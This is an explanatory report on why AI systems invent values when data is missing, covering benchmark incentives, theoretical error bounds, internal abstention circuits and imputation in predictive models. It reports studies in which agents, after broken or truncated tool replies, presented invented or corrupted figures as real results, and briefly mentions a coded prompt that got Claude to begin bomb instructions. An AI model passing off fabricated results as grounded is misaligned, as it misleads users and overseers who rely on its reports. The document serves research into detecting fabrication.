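# Why AI systems invent information when data is missing, and how deployers can detect and disclose it

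## What it means for an AI system to fill a gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to produce an output from incomplete information. A file fails to upload, a database returns an empty result, someone leaves a form field blank, or a question depends on a fact the system never learned. Some systems then stop and state what is missing. Many instead return a specific, plausible value, worded exactly like an answer based on real data. Such a value is a fabrication, meaning a specific value or statement presented as fact without support from anything the system received or reliably learned.

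Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic program to read chest X-rays. The network drops while a patient's image is uploading, so the program receives only the accompanying text (61 years old, three weeks of cough, possible pneumonia). It returns "Patchy shadowing in the right lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia", and the doctor reads this as one more finding in a long list. Even if the patient does have pneumonia, the sentence is a fabrication, because the program had no X-ray to read. This example is hypothetical, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models described images nobody had supplied.

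The X-ray is a missing input, meaning information that the task needs but that did not reach the system at run time. The program's finding lacked grounding because nobody could trace it to anything the program had received. The right output would have been an abstention, which declines to give a value because the information is insufficient. Even better would have been an honest report, which is an abstention that correctly states what is missing or what failed. The developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who puts it to use (in this case the clinic), are both responsible for getting such an output. Usually only the deployer can notice that a particular upload failed.

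### What each kind of model takes in and puts out

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. After the words "The chest X-ray shows", nearly all the likely continuations are findings. Many of these models also accept images, which the software converts into numbers and places alongside the text. If the image is missing, the same computation runs on the text alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) says that training data never include cases where the image is missing, so the model has not learned how to respond to them. An agent is a language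 model that software has connected to tools, such as a database or a web search, and the software adds each tool's reply to the text.

A predictive model takes in a row of values, such as age, blood pressure and the last three blood results, and outputs one number or category, such as a 12% risk of readmission to hospital. Its formula usually needs a value in every position, so any gap must be dealt with before the model can run. A common method is imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate computed from other values.

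A generative image model turns a description, or a blurred or partial picture, into a complete grid of pixels. A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript, and a speech synthesiser turns text into sound. An image model must give every pixel a value, so where the input does not determine a detail, the model supplies one that resembles its training images. Inventing detail is the purpose when the picture is an illustration, but it becomes fabrication when someone treats the picture as a record of what was there. The same applies to a transcript.

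By default, none of these computations includes a check on whether the needed information arrived. A developer has to train the model to abstain when it is missing, or a deployer has to check the input before it reaches the model.

### Four kinds of gap

The kind of gap matters mainly because a deployer can see some kinds from outside the model but not others.

A knowledge gap is a fact that the model did not reliably learn in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A deployer cannot see this kind of gap from outside, because nothing is missing from the question or input and no log lists the facts the model failed to learn.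 The closest thing to an outside test is described in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question in many wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the fact is accessible in the model, and if none does, the fact is probably absent or inaccessible. About ten wordings were enough for stable results. But the test needs questions whose answers the deployer already has, so it can show where a model has gaps in a subject area but cannot check a live query.

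An input that never arrived is the easiest gap to detect. Before the model runs, the deployer's software can check whether a file exists and contains any data. Checking the upload this way would have caught the clinic's failure.

Damaged or truncated inputs are harder to handle than missing ones because the system still receives some data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and deliberately broke their tools. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue as 32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned a truncated but plausible reply. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate of the four agents, fabricated in only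 5.5% of all faulted runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) distinguish signalled failures, where the tool's reply declares an error, from unsignalled ones, where the reply reports success but contains no usable data. With a typical operator's prompt, the model they tested never misreported a signalled failure. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest by their definition.

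The two experiments seem to disagree about truncation, which was the worst fault for Kaynar and colleagues but the least harmful unsignalled one for Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5%. The difference is probably due to their set-ups. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so there was visibly nothing to pass on, whereas half a sales table can still be added up to give a total. If so, a damaged input is dangerous when it can still pass for an answer, and a deployer can detect the damage only by checking the input's row count, file size and date against what was expected.

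A person reading a record can see that a field is blank, but often cannot tell what the blank means. A blank under "allergies" may mean that the patient has none, that nobody asked, or that the answer is in another system. Software between the record and the model can turn the blank into a zero or a default value. The model then receives an ordinary-looking number, and no one who reads the output can tell that the field was blank. The deployer has to look for blanks before this conversion happens.

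### The possible responses

A system can respond to any of these gaps in roughly five ways. Sethi and colleagues define four of them by whether the response gives a value, whether it carries a warning, whether it declines, and whether the stated reason for declining matches what happened. The fifth, the labelled estimate, is an addition to their scheme. The examples all use the clinic's missing X-ray.

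| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The image shows early pneumonia in the right lower lobe." |
| Hedged answer | "There may be early pneumonia in the right lower lobe, but image quality is limited." |
| Honest report | "No image reached the system, so there is no reading. Please upload the scan again." |
| Refusal with a false reason | "This program is not permitted to interpret chest X-rays." |
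| Labelled estimate | "No image reached the system. About 15% of past patients with this age and cough had pneumonia; this is not a reading of the scan." |

Sethi and colleagues count as fabrication both invented detail and what they call relay, where the model passes on a corrupted value as though it were the answer, or reads missing data as zero or "none". In the clinic, an invented "no sign of pneumonia" would be as much a fabrication as an invented finding of disease, and perhaps more dangerous, since clinicians are less likely to follow up a normal result.

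The hedged answer is a poor compromise in this example because its caveat is about image quality, so the doctor still believes that an image exists. A labelled estimate also gives a value with a caveat, but the caveat identifies what is missing and where the number comes from, so the doctor can decide whether a figure about other patients is useful.

A refusal with a false reason gives no value but still misinforms, because staff may try to fix permissions when they need to upload the file again. Sethi and colleagues count both these refusals and fabrications as dishonest. False refusals were rare in their main condition, where fabrications made up 13.95% of responses and adding false refusals raised the total to 14.10%. Reporting that data is missing is right only when it really is missing. A system that declines to read a usable X-ray is over-abstaining, and a clinic would soon stop using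 it.

### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication

Most people call this behaviour "hallucination". The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception without an outside stimulus. Computer-vision researchers borrowed it around 2000, with no negative sense, for software that adds plausible detail to low-resolution pictures of faces. In language generation it came to mean an error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard meaning as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That definition suited translation and summarising, which always have a source. Chatbots often have no source, and the term spread to falsehoods of every sort. When Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *The System Hallucination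 Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an earlier audit of 103 publications that found the same shift in meaning.

The psychiatric meaning of "hallucination" is one reason to object to using the word for AI errors. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for a schizophrenia journal, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on a brain region and receiving five references, three of which could not be found. Emsley points out that hallucinations are false perceptions, and the chatbot's references were not perceptions.

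"Confabulation" avoids that difficulty. Clinicians use it for false memories that a patient, often after brain damage, sincerely believes; *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) quotes the description "honest lying". According to *Confabulation* (2024), the term became more common because it implies neither sensory experience nor malice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted it in the generative AI profile that accompanies its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where it means "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and includes outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements. Researchers have also given the word narrower, conflicting senses. Kim and colleagues use it for an answer that stays wrong under every rewording of the question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty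 Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for arbitrary answers that change when the question is repeated.

The US Office of Research Integrity defines "fabrication" by scientists as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and Emsley took the word from there. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred it. The objection is that it sounds deliberate. The same federal definition of misconduct excludes honest error, and NIST records complaints that "fabrication" and "hallucination" both attribute human characteristics to software. The complaint has some merit, but the word can describe an output without implying a motive. The medical review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses it for the creation of sources or data that do not exist, and adds that it does not imply human-like intent to deceive.

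This report uses the term fabrication, as defined above, because it depends on whether anything supports the value, and a deployer can often check that without knowing the truth. Most of the other definitions depend on whether the content is false. NIST defines confabulation as erroneous content, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Under either definition, the clinic's program made no error if the patient happened to have pneumonia.

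### Why accuracy scores do not reveal it

Developers and buyers usually judge a system by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Most of these questions supply all the information the system needs, so they don't test whether it invents missing data. When information is missing, the scoring favours inventing it over reporting the gap.

A hypothetical test shows how much filling gaps can raise an accuracy score. Of 1,000 X-rays, 50 fail to load, and two programs are each right on 90% of the images they receive. When an image is missing, the first program returns "normal" and the second reports that the image is missing. If 80% of the patients with missing images are healthy, the first program gets 855 + 40 = 895 correct answers, or 89.5%, while the second gets 855, or 85.5%. If the test excludes the 50 failures, as most benchmarks would, both programs score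 90%. They differ in their fabrication rate, which is the share of trials with the needed information absent in which a system still asserts a value. That rate is 100% for the first program and zero for the second.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that headline metrics systematically reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They compare two of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, but it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues had reviewed ten widely used benchmarks a year earlier and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

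Lucky guesses can make up a large part of a score. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when all the images were removed. Tests of agents also hide invented information when they check only for the right answer. Sethi and colleagues observe that such tests give the same mark to an invented account balance and a truthful report that the database failed, because neither supplies the requested value.

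## Why language models answer when the information is absent

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and at every position an algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that came next more probable. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and scored answers to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, declines to answer when it lacks the information. Fabrication starts in pretraining, and post-training only partly removes it.

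In pretraining, the score at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model minimises this score by matching the frequencies in the text, and the score doesn't measure whether a statement is true or whether the thing it describes was present. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 training passages open with a request to describe a chest X-ray, and that 9,990 continue with a description and ten with a note that the image is missing. The best-scoring model gives a description a probability of 99.9%. The real proportions may be even more lopsided, because people write radiology reports about scans they have in front of them, so the X-ray mentioned in the training text was nearly always there.

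So when an upload fails and only the words reach the model, a description is still the likely continuation. To learn to respond differently, the model would need examples of words arriving without an image, which its training data lack. The first words of a description become part of the text that the model continues, which makes the rest of the description more likely. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, reports a similar effect. A coded prompt got Claude to begin instructions for making a bomb, and it switched to a refusal only after completing a grammatical sentence. When an image is missing, the resulting text describes it as though it were there, and removal tests have to distinguish this from an open guess about what the image might show.

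### Why true training text still produces false statements

Cleaner training text would not be enough to stop language models from inventing information. Kalai and colleagues (preprint, September 2025; *Nature*, April 2026) prove that a model that fits its training text well will assert some falsehoods, even if every statement in that text is true and the text contains plenty of "I don't know".

Their proof compares generating statements with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the true training distribution and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above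 1/|E|, the statement counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged false. The theorem is:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of true text that those statements make up.

The inequality follows from the two possible mistakes in the test. The first is to judge a false statement valid, which happens only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generating error as to the judging error. The second is to judge a true statement false because its probability is at or below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of true text. A well-calibrated model then also produces statements at or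 below the threshold about 30% of the time. Most of these must be false, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|.

This depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the above-threshold statements too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would improve the training score, so training tends to close the gap. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and useless at predicting text. The floor therefore applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training can bring the error rate below the floor by giving up calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

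This example applies the theorem to a person's birthday that was absent from the training data, and assumes that any true text about it gives the one correct date. The other 364 dates are false. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model judges every date false. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the judging error is 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%. In the remaining 0.3% of cases, the model would give the right date by luck, and that answer would be just as unsupported.

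### Facts seen once

The number of such people depends on the training text, and nobody can list the facts that a text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues address this with an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of a sample made up of things that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next draw will be something new. For example, if a naturalist's notebook contains many species sighted only once, there are probably many more that the naturalist has not yet seen.

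For language models, the theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern from which the model could work them out. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained on N examples is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the correction terms take away about one percentage point, leaving 18.9%. With only a million they take away more than twelve, so the guarantee is much weaker for a small training set. The theorem has a second half, which shows that some calibrated method achieves an error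 rate close to the singleton rate, so no one could raise the floor by much.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many other facts never appeared at all. The model can still get the facts it saw once right, since it may have memorised a date from a single obituary, for example. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

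Scholarly references are an exception. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat them widely, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their theory allows for such errors. For example, a model works on tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters difficult. In Kalai and colleagues' preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Singletons are therefore one source of error among several, and the bound should not be used to predict how often a model on sale today will fabricate information.

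The bound also doesn't explain the failed X-ray upload, because it concerns knowledge gaps, where no pattern in the training text could have supplied the answer. By contrast, the same simple check always settles whether a request includes an image. Under the theory, models can learn regularities such as spelling with few errors, and "no image, so no description" looks like such a regularity. This kind of fabrication has no statistical minimum, and developers could in principle make it rare by training on enough requests with missing inputs. It is probably still common because such examples are scarce and because of how developers score answers.

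### What a guess is worth

Many post-training techniques reduce the errors left by pretraining, but fabrication persists. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to choose between techniques and models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this kind of marking, answering beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam, where a student who is unsure does better to write "September 30" than "sometime in autumn", and better to write either than to leave a blank.

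This kind of marking affects how models behave because developers use the scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. A technique that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions will usually remove a few lucky correct guesses too, so the model scores lower on an accuracy leaderboard. Even WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks reviewed that gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, may favour invented answers. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair response that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

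The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors, as in some human exams. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than abstaining only when p > L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants only answers whose probability of being right exceeds t can set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average.

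| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess 30% likely to be right | Average score of a guess 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining scores zero in every row, so a well-behaved model would answer where the figure is positive and abstain where it is negative.

No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up figure for how many people a lift can carry. They propose "open rubric" evaluations, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess or abstain according to the instructions, and a test can measure whether it adjusts. Existing benchmarks could stay in use with a sentence added to each question.

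An experiment tested whether stating the scoring in the question changes which techniques look good, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the technique tested, the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, where the question does not mention scoring, the technique reduced errors but also reduced accuracy for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. When the question stated the scoring, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty tried. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so even accuracy rose slightly.

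In the same run, telling the models that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer raised their scores even without the technique. This scoring creates the same incentive as deducting one point for each error. On the equivalent scale with a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Deployers can therefore change how models answer by stating the credit for abstaining in the prompt, but the effect isn't large enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the technique, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

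Open rubrics can also separate knowledge from willingness to guess. Under ordinary marking, o4-mini got 20.6% of answers right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. When the question told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. The earlier lead came from o4-mini guessing more often.

These experiments show that openly stated scoring would reward techniques that reduce fabrication, but not that developers would adopt such scoring or that a model selected under it would fabricate less in use. Kalai and colleagues note that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so ordinary marking is closer to everyday conditions. Their categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining also leave out answers such as "I would guess...". Still, the scoring argument applies more widely than the statistical bound because it also covers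 missing inputs, as with the program that gained accuracy by returning "normal" for X-rays that had failed to load. An output form with a field that cannot be left blank puts similar pressure on the model at run time.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Researchers have also looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or abstain. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified features that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Strengthening or weakening these features could make a model decline questions about people it had facts on, or invent attributes for people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features were found in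 the model before post-training, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have put an existing recognition mechanism to a new use.

In 2025, Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model say it has insufficient information is on by default. When a question is about something the model has many facts about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that circuit and the model answers. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the circuit stays on and the model declines. The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model then said, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

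This suggests how fabrication can arise without anyone interfering. A name may be familiar enough to activate the "known entity" features even though the model has no other facts about the person. The default then wrongly switches off, and the model produces something plausible. If the same holds for topics, a missing X-ray would be an especially bad case, because everything in "describe this chest X-ray" is familiar. This is conjecture, since the examples here concern people. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that parts of what it reveals may be artefacts of the tools.

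Not all language models seem to decline by default when they don't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 concerned events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all questions of that type named a year. The model declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. A recent date in the question, rather than a lack of knowledge alone, seems to have triggered the refusals.

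Kazei found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's internal state that controls whether a response opens like a refusal, but found no comparable feature for fabrication. This suggests that the model answers by default, and that a fabrication is an ordinary attempt at an answer when the fact is missing. Pushing the internal state towards refusal made every response open like a refusal, but only about a third were real refusals. In the rest, the model went back to supplying content. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state worked equally well.

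The two accounts are compatible if models can have different defaults. Anthropic trains Claude against fabrication and describes its tendency to decline as a product of that training. Kazei notes that Meta's Llama 3 models went through a post-training stage that generated refusals for questions they had answered confidently but wrongly, and that no similar stage appears in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. The developer's post-training probably largely determines the default, so a deployer cannot assume that two models will behave the same way when information is missing.

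### The commit-abstain circuit

The most systematic evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examined ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains questions with no definite answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages, some of which lack the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing in the unanswerable versions.

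The researchers take their measurement just before the model writes its first word. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which software then converts into a probability. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the opening of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers count all the others as beginning an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining tokens. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or above, and towards abstaining if it is below zero. On one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, which made the highest-scoring answering token about 26 times as probable as the highest-scoring abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

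The margin contains a good deal of information about whether a question is answerable. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.91. Unanswerable questions therefore tend to have lower margins, but often not below zero. On average, 27% of them had a margin of zero or more, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

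To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to see which ones stayed open or closed despite pressure to do the opposite. Between 2% and 12% of components affected the margin. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Through about the first 80% of the layers, the margin rises in much the same way whether the model will correctly decline a question or fabricate an answer. After that, it falls sharply for questions the model will decline and keeps rising for a while for the others.

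The late correction is also weak. When the researchers doubled or tripled the output of the abstention components, wrongful answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying that output by 100 or 1,000 still left a substantial share of wrongful answers, whereas multiplying the output of the early, answer-promoting components by ten nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions. The early components evidently also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because removing them made the models answer more often and left them much worse at telling the two apart.

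These models wrongly abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so simply making them more cautious would increase over-abstention. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the relevant components separately, before the model adds them into a single margin. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. The model therefore loses some useful information when it combines the components. Deployers need access to the model's internals to use such a classifier, which rules out most commercial models that run on the developer's servers.

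This study covers some missing inputs as well as knowledge gaps, because SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue supply texts that do not contain the answer. It does not cover absent images, empty tool replies, or wrong answers to questions the model could have answered. The classifier also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether the largest commercial models contain a similar circuit.

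### Objections to the incentive account

Critics of the scoring argument mostly accept that benchmarks reward guessing, but they dispute how much that explains. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct rebuttal, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute fabrication to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer works with statistical relations between words and has no representation of facts or objects to check a sentence against. On their account, fabrication is part of how the model works "rather than a correctable artifact", and no change in scoring would remove it.

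The *Nature* version appeared four months later without citing the rebuttal, and it maintains the opposite view, that hallucination is an outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The two positions are closer on pretraining, since the theorem also implies that some errors are unavoidable at that stage. The preprint states that the analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so a different network design trained to fit the same text would have the same lower bound on errors. The main disagreement is about what later training can correct, and the evidence goes against the stronger form of the rebuttal. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions where o4-mini abstained on under 3%, so developers can change the behaviour a great deal without abandoning the transformer. The commit-abstain results also show that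 models carry usable information about whether a question is answerable. Neither finding shows that later training could correct the problem completely.

A middle position is that incentives make an existing problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data make some fabrication inevitable, and that evaluation and training practices increase it. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Kalai and colleagues come close to it in OpenAI's summary of their work, which says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

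Others object on commercial grounds. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that consumers want confident answers to any question, and that estimating a model's certainty takes much more computation than guessing. The *Nature* experiment supports the point about computation, at least for the technique it tested, which needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one. Live Science accepts that the extra computation is worthwhile in some fields, presumably including clinical care. The objection also applies mainly to knowledge gaps, where someone has to estimate how certain the model is. Checking whether an X-ray file arrived takes almost no computation.

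## How predictive models handle missing values

A predictive model usually needs a number in every position, so somebody has chosen a rule for filling the blanks, whereas nobody chooses in advance the value a language model invents. A bank's credit model may have no income figure for an applicant, and a hospital's triage model may have no blood result for a patient who has just arrived. *missForestPredict*, which presents a method for filling such gaps, mentions measuring devices that fail to record or transmit data. With the blanks filled, the model still produces an ordinary-looking score.

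For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. One described the choice, when an item is missing, as whether to "just operate in its absence" or assume the item is true or false. Either can be reasonable, but an assumed value becomes a fabrication when someone later mistakes it for a measurement.

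### What goes into the blank

The table shows the usual options for handling a patient without a blood test. In this hypothetical example, tested patients average 3.0, and an alarm goes off above 2.5.

| Method | What the model receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, or a code such as −1 | A zero looks like a very low result |
| Mean | 3.0 | Every untested patient looks like an average tested one |
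| Last value carried forward | The patient's previous result | The patient may have changed since |
| Regression | An estimate from age, pulse and other values | The estimates lack the natural scatter of real results |
| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values, one in each copy of the data | It takes much more computation |
| Generative imputer | A value from a neural network trained to imitate real records | Nobody can tell the fill from a measurement |
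| Default branch | No number; a decision tree sends the patient down a preset branch | The branch suits the reasons for blanks in the training data |
| Language model | A number written after reading the rest of the record | General knowledge may not fit these patients |

Regression can fill gaps in several columns together. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) starts with rough fills, predicts each incomplete column from all the others in turn, and repeats the cycle. MissForest works similarly but predicts with random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. One type of generative imputer trains two neural networks against each other. The first fills the blanks and the second learns to identify the filled values, so training favours fills that are indistinguishable from measurements.

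A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a blood result is above 2.5, and a missing value neither passes nor fails. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) describes how the widely used program XGBoost handles this. During training, XGBoost tries sending the cases with missing values down the left branch, the right branch or into a group of their own, and it keeps the option with the smallest prediction error.

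### Why the value is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data into three types, based on what affects the probability that a value is missing. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of each type.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory technician forgets to record a result.
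- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on information that the record does contain. Height is missing more often for patients of a certain weight and sex, and the record gives both.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the unseen value. A doctor does not order a lactate test because the result will probably be normal.

*Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* reports that blanks of the first kind are rare in clinical data. It also notes that some critically ill patients cannot undergo certain tests. In those cases, unlike with the lactate test, the sickest patients have the blanks.

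A deployer can check whether blanks are completely random by testing whether the other columns predict which entries are blank. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) did this for nine fields and got AUROCs from 0.69 to nearly 1. Chance would give 0.5, so the blanks in those fields were not completely random.

No check of the recorded data can distinguish "at random" from "not at random", because that would require the missing values themselves. Suppose that 600 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have blood results averaging 3.0 and 400 have no result. Whether the missing results would have averaged 3.0 or 1.5, the hospital would hold the same 600 results and 400 blanks. Molenberghs and colleagues stated in a 2008 paper, cited in *DeepJoint* (2022), that every model of data missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the recorded data equally well. The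 hospital therefore needs outside evidence, which it could get by asking doctors why they skip the test or by testing a sample of the patients who would normally go without.

### What a single fill hides

Suppose the 400 patients have no result because their doctors saw no need for the test, and their true average is 1.5. Mean-filling gives each of them a result of 3.0, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5, so the system flags all 400. If their true results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about nine are above the threshold. Filling with zero would flag none of the 400 and miss those nine. Mean-filling also overstates the average for all 1,000 patients, giving 3.0 when the true figure is (600 × 3.0 + 400 × 1.5)/1,000 = 2.4.

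Mean-filling also makes this wrong average look more precise than it is. The standard error of an average, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. If the 600 tested patients' results have a standard deviation of 1, the correct standard error is 1/√600 = 0.041. After filling, the software counts 1,000 results. Since the 400 filled-in results all equal the mean, the standard deviation falls to about √0.6 = 0.775. The stated standard error is then 0.775/√1,000 = 0.0245, or 60% of the correct value.

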